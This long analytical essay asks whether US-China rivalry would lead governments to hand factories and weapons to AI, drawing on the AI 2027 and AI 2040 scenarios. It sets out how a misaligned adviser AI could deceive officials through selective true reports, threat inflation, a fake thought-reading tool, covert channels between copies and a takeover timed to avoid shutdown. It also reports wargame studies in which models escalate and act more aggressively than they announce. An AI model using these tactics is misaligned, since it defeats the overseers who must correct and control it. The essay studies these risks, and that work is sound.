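The race argument can be a convenient way to escape rules and still be true. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) agrees that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line but holds that the contest matters a great deal, because AI could let an authoritarian government watch and repress people without needing many loyal human enforcers. China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic thinks the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

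Anthropic has an interest in this, since Chinese models compete with its own. But it agrees with Abiri on one point. It says that if the two countries are nearly level, companies will feel pressure to skip safety work and governments may hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind. Abiri would keep the rules, while Anthropic would widen the American lead to ease that fear. Anthropic's plan works only if the United States then uses its lead to be careful, but in AI 2027 the President treats that lead as a reason to continue.

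Alexander thinks that competition with China would make governments let an AI out of its datacenter, but he does not think it is a good reason to oppose safety rules. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated what such rules cost. Two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities together spend about $20 million a year, whereas training a next-generation model might cost $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to perhaps 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. America would then train models 9.8 times the size of China's instead of 10 times.

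He also put the value of a tenfold advantage in computing power at one to two years. On that scale, a 2% rise in costs would lose less than one percent of the lead (log 1.02 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.0086), or three to six days. If he were badly wrong and safety rules doubled the cost of training, the loss would be about four to seven months. Selling advanced chips to China would matter more. Alexander cites an estimate that it could cut the American advantage to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same scale. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have favored such sales. Alexander doubts that a sober analysis of the race could support both positions.

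His estimate leaves out rules that impose a fixed wait. If all work stopped for a 30-day review, it would take more time than everything he counted, though in practice a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. He also limits the claim to training models. He expects China to compete mainly in applications, such as factories and drones, and thinks the wrong regulation there could hurt America badly. This fits what he told Patel about special zones. Someone who accepts his whole argument would keep the safety tests on Agent-5 and still want to speed up the permits for its factories.

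### Whether AI 2027 feeds the race

If talk of a race helps to cause one, a widely read story about a race might do so too. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it, and they think talk of a race can create a security dilemma in this way. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, challenges the same framing. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the collection's contributors warn the framing could become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

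AI 2027 seems open to this charge. Americans read in it that China will steal their models and nationalize its AI research, and Chinese readers read that an American president will refuse a treaty because he is winning. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days after publication. Many left out the rivalry, and one, which ran on two mainstream news sites, gave a timeline with everything about China removed. Most attracted few readers. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with about 155,000 views. Many people there objected to what they saw as an anti-China bias, some suspected an attempt to influence American policy, and a few wanted Beijing to be more hawkish in return.

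That is a small sample of online comment, and it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Their actions are better evidence. More than a year later, the AI Futures Project saw no sign that Beijing had merged China's AI companies as the story predicted. If AI 2027 was pushing China into a race, the effect was not yet visible.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He had read a warning about racing and still gave the main argument for it. The story may have made that argument more vivid for him, but he had already made similar ones in Paris that February, before it came out. A congressional commission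 had also called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI in November 2024.

The authors reply that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they have "no desire to hype AI". They asked for criticism and offered prizes for rival scenarios. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes a race, accepts this and describes the one in AI 2027 as "predicted, not endorsed". This settles the authors' intent, but a forecast can have effects that its authors did not want. Their later work answers the charge better. They propose a deal, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips and keep them in datacenters that both can inspect. They designed the deal to work even if each side expects the other to cheat, so a reader can fully accept their account of the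 rivalry and still support an alternative to racing.

Both endings of AI 2027 also show what racing can lead to, and in one of them nearly everyone dies. Leaving out the rivalry would have had a drawback too, because a government that has never imagined giving AI control of factories and weapons cannot prepare to refuse. On present evidence, AI 2027 has probably added little to a race that companies and officials were already promoting.

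### An argument that needs no inventor

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that by September 2026 leaders at three of those companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported a coordinated slowdown for safety reasons. Trump rejected it, treating leadership in AI as part of the contest with China. His allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

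When the companies asked for restraint, the President used the race argument against them, and the people who had promoted it could not withdraw it. This complicates the critics' account, because the argument should have lost its force at that point if it were only a way for companies to escape rules. The President may sincerely believe it, and he also has political reasons to look tough on China.

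A misaligned AI could therefore use arguments and legal methods that already exist. Many officials say in public that speed matters more than caution, and governments have already shortened reviews, opened federal land and considered zones with their own rules. The AI would only have to add the proposal that an AI should do the planning, which it could present as another way to save time. *AI 2027* portrays its misaligned AI, Agent-4, as impatient with rules, comparing it to a chief executive who dreams that someone will "cut the red tape".

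Officials can discount a lobbyist's claims because they know who pays him. The intelligence official who heard Altman's story about China also heard him ask for billions of dollars. Agent-5 asks for no money and owns no shares, and by mid-2028 the generals have had months of good advice from it. They might reasonably discount what it says about China because OpenBrain would profit from the contracts, but they would be looking for the wrong motive, and a promise from OpenBrain to build the weapons at cost might reassure them.

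## Would the handover happen without a rival?

Alexander expects rivalry to get AI out of the datacenter sooner, and Kokotajlo thinks financial incentives would do so anyway. Both could be right, because a rival might be necessary for the handover to happen at all, or might only affect its speed or form. Without a rival, the handover might happen more slowly, or with fewer weapons, more human approval and ordinary rules still in place.

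A war can be the reason a technology arrives when and how it does without being the reason it arrives at all, as with penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and drug companies would surely have learned to mass-produce it eventually. The Second World War explains why they managed it by 1944 and why soldiers got it before civilians did.

The AI Futures Project has written several versions of the handover. In some, the American AI is honest, and in others the arms race has ended or a treaty limits it.

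| Case | Is there a rival? | Is the AI misaligned? | Do zones appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending, mid-2028 | Yes, in an open arms race | Yes, on both sides | Yes, in both countries |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Yes, in an open arms race | Only the Chinese one | Yes, in both countries |
| Slowdown ending, October 2028 | Yes, but a treaty has calmed things | Only the Chinese one | Existing industry keeps growing |
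| Race ending, late 2029 | The arms race is officially over | Yes, the one AI that replaced both | Yes, new ones around the world |
| AI 2040, in the 2030s | Yes, under a deal that each side can check | Possibly, so people guard it closely | Yes, with all parties monitoring |

### An honest AI and the same zones

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its work from them. They shut it down and build a series of safer models, starting with one whose reasoning they can read. As a result, the company loses its lead, and by December 2027 its AI is about as capable as DeepCent's. The President has meanwhile pushed OpenBrain's American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

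By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is loyal and better than the top human experts at nearly every mental task. When asked how to proceed, it gives three options. The United States could keep its AIs confined and let China gain an overwhelming advantage. It could race until it can defeat China militarily or bring down its government from within, at the risk of a nuclear war that Chinese officials are already hinting at. Or it could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The President chooses to race under the slogan "We win, they lose," which Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow from the investor Marc Andreessen. Both countries then announce special economic zones.

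Nobody has deceived the Americans at this point in the slowdown ending. Safer-3 lists a deal with China among the options and identifies the main danger of racing. The special economic zones still appear, several months earlier than in the race ending. Officials who want to beat China can therefore put AI in charge of building factories without a deceptive adviser persuading them to do it.

The President races because he hopes to win, much as he does in November 2027 in the race ending. Fear of falling behind is a reason to reject the first option, but a deal would also have addressed that fear, with less risk of war. If he had wanted only safety, a rival close behind might not have been enough to make him race.

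DeepCent's model is still misaligned in this case, and it makes similar arguments in Beijing, so disloyal advice may partly explain the Chinese half of the buildup. If China had held back, the American zones might have been smaller or grown more slowly.

The Americans also cannot be sure that their own AI is honest. In April, while OpenBrain is developing a superintelligence called Safer-4, some people beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the tests meant to catch a disloyal AI. The company continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be loyal, but if it had been disloyal and good at hiding it, the company would have seen much the same evidence and probably made the same decision.

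### Growth after the arms race

In both endings the military reason for the zones eventually weakens, but industry keeps growing because the factories already exist and people want what they make. In the slowdown ending, both countries agree to a treaty in July 2028 and then start replacing their AI chips under inspection. The arms buildup slows over the summer, but robots and factories are still multiplying exponentially in October. A year later, robots are commonplace and many diseases have cures.

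In the race ending, governments around the world allow new zones in late 2029, after the arms race has formally ended. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a parenthesis that the new zones are "not a hard sell" because the early investors are now trillionaires. Much of the new manufacturing is for space exploration. Some of the host countries presumably took no part in the arms race, and they accept zones even though the rest of the world had watched the race in horror.

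In AI 2027, the AI asks in early 2030 to build in areas where people live. It gets permission partly because trillions of dollars are at stake and partly because it controls government and media. This is the scenario's closest case to a handover for money alone, but it is a poor test of whether the handover would happen without a rival. By then the AI has the factories and has captured the political institutions, and everyone knows it could overpower humans. A government has far less freedom to refuse in 2029 than in mid-2028.

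The situation in the slowdown ending in October 2028 is a somewhat better test. The American AI is loyal, and voters are about to choose a president in an election that the Oversight Committee has kept mostly fair. The test is still imperfect because the factories are already running there too.

Starting a robot economy is probably much harder than continuing one. Officials have to waive rules for something nobody has seen work to create the first zones, while anyone who proposes a later zone can point to the fortunes the earlier ones made. The late cases show that an established robot economy can keep growing without an arms race, but they are weak evidence that it could have started without one.

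### AI 2040: a buildup that both countries can inspect

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in his Astral Codex Ten post that the plan assumes a wise American government, while other countries behave as they plausibly would and cheat when it benefits them. But the project regards the consequences of the plan as predictions. AI 2040 is therefore decent evidence of what its authors expect AI to do to an economy once the race is under control, but not evidence that anyone will control the race. They put the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

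In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, a year before AI would have fully taken over AI research. China has its own fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The two countries jointly inspect the chips. Companies still train AIs and sell their services, but both countries raise the permitted level of ability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and plan to spend roughly a decade making sure that anything smarter would be safe.

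Below that ceiling, AI runs a great deal, including most white-collar work, and robots build apartment buildings. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. By 2032–33 the economy is growing at about 85% a year, doubling roughly every thirteen and a half months. Countries agree not to let it double more than once a year, and they enforce this by limiting computing power and trading shares of the total.

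The zones in AI 2027 would also double about once a year if they had to rely on their own output. So under the deal, the whole economy eventually grows about as fast as the arms race's factories would on their own, but it takes longer to reach that speed. In AI 2027, the robot economy reaches it within about a year of AI taking over AI research. In AI 2040, this takes two or three years from the date when AI would have taken over that research. Some of that delay comes from using weaker AI, so not all of it is due to ending the arms race.

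One of Alexander's figures is hard to reconcile with the limit on growth. He says the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, which is three doublings a year. He adjusts for falling prices and ties the dividend to computing power, so its growth may be a poor guide to how quickly factories multiply.

AI 2040 also has special economic zones, partly because of rivalry. Alexander worries that unequal growth could start another arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The countries therefore confine growth that relies on AI to zones they all monitor closely.

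These zones have almost the opposite purpose to the 2028 zones in AI 2027, where builders go to escape the usual inspections. In AI 2040, builders go to the zones because inspectors won't let them build anywhere else. Two countries that distrust each other may therefore supervise AI more closely than either would have alone, provided each can see what the other is doing. If they can't, the same distrust pushes them toward zones like those in AI 2027.

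AI gets control of weapons too, but only at the end. Around 2040, when people are very sure it is loyal, they give it the final say over nuclear missiles, while human governments keep making policy. This is meant to ensure that the AI will refuse if a leader tries to launch missiles for no reason. No arms race is driving the handover, though Alexander includes nuclear war and a collapse of the deal among the dangers the handover should remove. A world that had solved alignment and restrained its rivalries might still choose to put an AI in charge of its most dangerous weapons.

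### If the deal breaks down

Alexander thinks a breakdown is the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points out that treaties limited Russian and American nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide about 1.5% of its chips and train a military AI on them, although the project calculates that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

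In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, Kokotajlo worries that if the countries started racing again after some years, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and everything would happen faster. If the deal fails, he wants them to destroy the datacenters built since it was made, so that they return roughly to where they started. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

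The US and China started in a race, which the project calls Plan D. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo described the choice facing the president in the scenario. One option is to let AIs improve themselves and put them "in charge of more and more things faster than China can". In that description, handing control to AI is the way to race, and if a deal fails, the pressure to hand over control returns immediately.

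Destroying datacenters would also leave the factories standing. If industry doubled every year from 2032 and the deal failed in 2036, each country would have sixteen times as much industry as in 2032. Many robots might stand idle at first for lack of computing power, but the factories could help replace the lost computers. A misaligned AI would then have much less to ask for than Agent-5 did in 2028, because people would already have built most of what it needed.

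The years before the breakdown might still be worthwhile if researchers used them to learn how to make AI safe or catch it lying. Kokotajlo is not very confident even if the deal holds, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

### At all, this fast, in this form

In every case, AI ends up running much of industry. AI 2027 evidently assumes that this would eventually happen even without an arms race. That is probably right, because cheap goods and cures for diseases would attract people in any country.

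A rival affects how fast the handover happens much more than whether it happens. In the race ending, Agent-5 spreads through the armed forces about seven months after it arrives. Under Plan A, AI gets the final say over nuclear weapons eleven years after the deal. For factories the difference is a few years, partly because profit, like fear of a rival, is a reason to give AI control of them.

The strongest evidence on what form the handover would take is a footnote to the three options. AI 2027 says there that a deal could bring AI into society more slowly, with more attention to peaceful uses and less to weapons. It also says that Safer-3 is still somewhat unsure about its successors and thinks that more time could help it lower the risk of losing control of them. So under a calmer rivalry, in the same month and with the same AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues still expect AI to spread through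 the economy, but more cautiously and with fewer weapons.

Public opinion in the slowdown ending supports the same conclusion. In March 2028, a month after the zones are announced, most voters want AI to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, and all the candidates promise to be tough on its leaders. But they also promise to win the race with China, and the zones go ahead. Without China, a candidate could have promised to close the zones with little to explain. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in the real United States there is plenty of demand for regulation whatever China does. He now partly regrets that Plan A has so little domestic regulation before the deal.

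However, Agent-5 might overcome voters' opposition even in a country with no rival. An AI that can keep people happy about losing their jobs might also win permits and exemptions. It would have more trouble persuading generals to give up human approval of weapons, because they would not need to act faster than an enemy.

### What five stories can show

These cases are much weaker evidence than five historical episodes would be, because the same small group of people wrote them and the two endings of AI 2027 share everything up to October 2027. If the authors overestimate how strongly governments react to rivals, they will have made the same mistake in each case. The cases show what the authors find plausible and whether their beliefs are consistent.

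The scenario's events can still be informative where the authors might easily have written something else. In the slowdown ending, AI 2027 gives the President an honest AI and a reasonable deal. The authors could have made this ending more hopeful by having him take the deal, but they thought he was more likely to race.

None of the stories leaves out the rival altogether. The best test would be a story about a misaligned superintelligence in the only country able to build one, but nobody at the project has published such a story. In the suggestions for further research in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios and says that no other plan has been publicly worked out in nearly as much depth. The organizers of a tabletop exercise could also test the question by giving several groups of players the same Agent-5, leaving out the Chinese team in half of the games,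 and seeing whether the American players still hand over the factories. The result would still depend on what the players found natural, but nobody would have written the ending in advance.

### Whether Agent-5 would have waited

Even if American officials had refused the zones in 2028, Agent-5 might simply have asked again later. AI 2027 says in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than about speed. If waiting ten years reduced what it could collect in space by a millionth, it should still wait as long as this raised its chance of success by even slightly more than a millionth. By this reasoning, Agent-5 could let companies build robots at an ordinary commercial pace, then take over around 2040.

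Its successor, Consensus-1, is similarly patient. People could not resist it by late 2029, but it waits until mid-2030. That wait is long by human standards, according to the story, but still less than a year.

But waiting is also risky for Agent-5. A new president might distrust it, or a competitor might build an AI good enough to expose it. If people had a 2% chance each year of finding out what Agent-5 wants and shutting it down, the risk would be about 4% over two years and 18% over ten. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the ten-year risk would be only 1%. An AI that cares mainly about reliability would therefore want to move quickly if it thought people might still catch it. The arms race lets it do so without breaking the rules, because officials also want the factories built quickly.

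How much the rivalry helps Agent-5 therefore depends on how secure Agent-5 already is. If people had lost their last plausible chance of control by the end of 2027, as the story suggests, Agent-5 could have waited with little risk, and without China the main difference would have been a later takeover. If people could still have caught Agent-5 in 2028 or 2029, the rivalry helped it much more, because it shortened the time Agent-5 depended on people who might turn against it.

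Taking China out of the story would also remove DeepCent-2, the only entity in early 2028 that really understands what Agent-5 is doing. The generals would be in less of a hurry, and Agent-5 might be too, since it would have one less danger to prepare for. People would then have more years to discover the problem, although by that time Agent-5 has subverted the systems meant to monitor it.

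## Could an AI adviser create the threat it offers to answer?

The arms race helps a misaligned AI most while people can still stop the AI. If the rivalry eased during that time, the AI would have a reason to revive it. One way is threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's strength or intentions as more dangerous than the evidence supports. Critics accuse technology companies of doing this to avoid regulation. Agent-5 would have more opportunity to do it than a lobbyist who gets an occasional hour with an official, because almost everyone with access to Agent-5 in AI 2027 talks to it for hours every day.

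### An alarming briefing in which everything is true

Suppose American agencies collect 100 reports on a Chinese missile plant. Twenty suggest that the plant is expanding, and eighty show nothing unusual. An AI adviser could mislead a general by giving him only ten of the twenty, even though all ten are accurate. Checking those ten would not reveal the omission, so the general would have to ask for the other ninety, and he relies on an adviser because he has no time to read them.

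The adviser can also describe the worst case as the likely one. If the plant has a 10% chance of making 200 missiles a year and a 90% chance of making 20, the average is 38. Planning for 200 means preparing for more than five times the average. Military planners have good reason to prepare for bad cases, so the general may take this for ordinary prudence. People who later cite the 200 in a budget request or a speech usually leave out that it had only a 10% chance.

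An AI adviser can offer itself as the remedy to a frightened general, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027 when it promises new weapons within months. The adviser can then make every delay look like a loss. OpenBrain's lead is three months in November 2027, so a three-month review seems to use up the whole lead, but this ignores anything the review might discover about Agent-5. A few critics notice that the AI seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt it, but their evidence is circumstantial and officials ignore them.

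Secrecy keeps the critics' evidence circumstantial. Newspapers and Congress could judge OpenBrain's AI for themselves after a memo leaked in October 2027, but few outsiders can judge a classified briefing on Chinese missiles. The copies of Agent-5 that handle such material run on separate, secure computers, although Agent-5 has created loopholes that let them pass useful secrets to the other copies. The secrecy rules therefore stop two suspicious officials from sharing what they know, while the copies of Agent-5 can still share information.

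A lie would add risk for little gain. One photograph can disprove a false claim about a factory, and the general would then doubt everything else the adviser had told him. If someone finds the ninety missing reports, the adviser can answer that it judged them less important, and making that judgment is part of its job. Agent-5 does deceive people when the truth would get it shut down. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test and then wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. It has less need to lie about China because the facts there are already alarming.

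One set of experiments suggests that true statements may be less persuasive than this argument assumes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AIs discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. AIs that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. An AI told to use only accurate information was much worse at promoting the theories. But few accurate facts support a typical conspiracy theory, whereas the threat in AI 2027 is partly real. Keeping to the truth would weaken an adviser much less there, because the China of 2028 has a superhuman AI and strong reasons to arm.

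### How two warnings can come true

In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of simple equations. The version below adds an adviser to each government. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Each side's arms, x, change at the rate

k·a·y − m·x + g

where y is the rival's arms, a is how strongly a government reacts to them, m is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is a constant push to arm, such as an old grievance. The adviser enters through k, the factor by which it exaggerates the rival's arms. An honest adviser has a k of 1.

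Let a = 0.5, m = 1 and g = 1, and suppose both advisers exaggerate by the same factor, k. Each side's arms then stop changing at x = g ÷ (m − k·a), or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5k). With honest advisers (k = 1), this level is 2. The table shows what happens if both sides start at 2 and the advisers begin to exaggerate.

| Exaggeration (k) | What each government first hears the rival has | Where both sides settle | Years to get halfway there, if the rates are yearly |
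|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | already there |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 2 or more | 4 or more | nowhere; both keep arming | – |

At k = 1.5, each adviser tells its government that the rival has 3 when it really has 2. Both governments arm in response and end up with 4, which is more than the exaggerated figure. Each adviser then reports 6, and it can defend that number by pointing out that its earlier one was too low. With these values, arms end up above the first warning whenever both advisers exaggerate by the same factor below 2.

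An adviser has more trouble making an exaggerated warning come true when it is the only one exaggerating. If only the American adviser inflates by half, the United States settles at 2.8 and China at 2.4, well short of the 3 in the warning. In AI 2027, both governments have an adviser that exaggerates. The two AIs also have a secret agreement, but the result in the equations doesn't depend on it, because each adviser only has to alarm its own government.

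Cheaper weapons have a similar effect. If robots reduce the cost of arming so that m falls from 1 to 0.75, two governments with honest advisers also settle at 4. Someone who saw only the arsenals could not tell whether bad advice or cheaper production had caused the buildup.

The equations assume that governments react in a fixed way, and they understate the lasting effects of dishonest advice. If both advisers become honest, arms in the model drift back down to 2. In reality, the factories, which are Agent-5's goal, would still be standing.

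By the same reasoning, if human advisers already exaggerate by half, replacing them with honest, accurate AIs would cut both arsenals from 4 to 2. Rendall and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that advanced AI might reduce misperception between states and help them monitor arms control. The Cold War offers some evidence of how badly people did these things without AI.

### The bomber gap, the missile gap and Team B

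At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union made its fleet of jet bombers look larger than it was. The next year, an American U-2 spy plane photographed bombers at one Soviet base. Analysts estimated the fleet's size by assuming other bases held similar numbers, but the whole fleet was at that base. The supposed "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force most, because it justified a bomber force that peaked at more than 2,500. Further U-2 flights had disproved the gap by 1960. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the leaders of Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, disliked the correction.

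In 1957 a US government committee warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his successful presidential campaign. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the widely differing forecasts that US agencies had made the year before of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have ready to launch. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* contains a new estimate from September 1961, which put the number at 10–25 launchers.

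| Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast compared with the later estimate | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 8–20 times too high | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 6–15 times too high | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 2–5 times too high | 200 |

The Air Force, which would have received most of the money for an American response, had the highest forecast. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget and had the lowest. This is roughly what one would expect if each service chose the reading of uncertain evidence that suited it. But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, since even the lowest forecast was at least double the later estimate.

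These differences could have decided a war. An earlier assessment, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, described three possible Soviet missile programs. Under the fastest-growing one, Soviet planners could have been confident by about mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in their first salvo. With 10–25 launchers, they had no prospect of doing so.

The US corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles in stages. In early 1960, a group from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency searched for missiles that were ready to fire. It reported in April that the Soviets had one operational site. The official estimate, which projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year, remained in force. In March 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted all the evidence re-examined, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE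 11-8-61* (1961). As late as September, a memo that the State Department has since published described estimates from "a few" missiles to 125. Satellite photographs settled most of the argument that month.

The correction therefore came about four years after the first public alarm, and 17 months after a government group had found good evidence against it. Agent-5 needs much less time. If it exaggerated China's weapons in mid-2028 and people took 17 months to find out, they would know in late 2029, when the first zones are already full.

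The American buildup also continued after the error was corrected. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in long-range missiles, so the gap that had been imaginary in 1960 was now real. Moscow had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so the episode only loosely matches Richardson's equations.

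By the mid-1970s, critics were making the opposite complaint. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, accused the CIA of consistently underestimating Soviet forces, with some justification for the late 1960s. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an outside panel, Team B, to reassess the evidence, and it concluded that the agency had been too complacent. Team B found no sign that the Soviets had a working way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, a standard under which no evidence could have cleared them.

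Opponents of arms control gained from Team B's report, which supported the case for the buildup that followed. The CIA took until 1983 to conclude that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976, and some of the panel's claims stood until the Soviet Union collapsed. Team B was more alarmist than the first team, even though people often recommend a second team as protection against biased advice.

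### Language models in war games

No AI took part in these episodes, but researchers have since tested language models in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had five models, including GPT-4, make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations, while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. Twelve newer models behaved similarly in a 2025 study.

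Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 64–86% of its games. Eight of the options were concessions, but no model ever made even a minimal one.

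Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game it played with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If deadlines affect human commanders in the same way, an adviser could push them toward escalation by setting one. No humans played, so the games don't test this. They do suggest that if a general asks a second AI to check Agent-5's advice and repeats Agent-5's deadline in his question, the deadline may distort the second answer too.

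Claude's record shows the risk of judging an adviser by its past reliability. When little was at stake, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. The generals in AI 2027 trust Agent-5 after months of good advice on matters where it had nothing to lose by being honest. However, Payne's rules let the models bluff against an enemy, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would deceive their own government.

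Other studies have found that wording affects models' decisions. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the researchers primed them with coercion, and a prompt that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed a model's decisions. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has some control over the answer, and three AIs that all receive Agent-5's description of the crisis do not give independent opinions.

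*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in simulated crises, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The humans fell somewhere in the middle of the range of models. All of these experiments are only weak evidence about Agent-5, because the models were making decisions for a country, had no secret goal, and did not have to convince a general.

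### How persuasive an AI can be

Persuasion experiments come closer to what happens between Agent-5 and the generals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with skilled people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

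The AIs seem to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a two-hour briefing would contain more than 300, and a general's staff could check only a few of them before he had to decide.

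The AIs' advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points). Generals may be harder to persuade because they know far more about missiles than these participants knew about British policy, but nobody has run the experiment on generals.

Time did more to weaken the AIs' effect on people's views. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal for an election months away, but much less for an order that a general signs the same afternoon. Agent-5 can also repeat its case the next day.

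The best evidence against strong AI persuasion comes from a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, one was unmodified, and one was unmodified until a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

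They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. All three mainly consider large numbers of voters, most of whom would rather not discuss politics. Generals have to think about China, and they ask Agent-5 to make its case. The 21-point figure therefore probably fits their situation better than the 1-point figure, although they have staff, classified files and years of experience that the participants lacked.

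Generals might also argue less with Agent-5 than with a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless.

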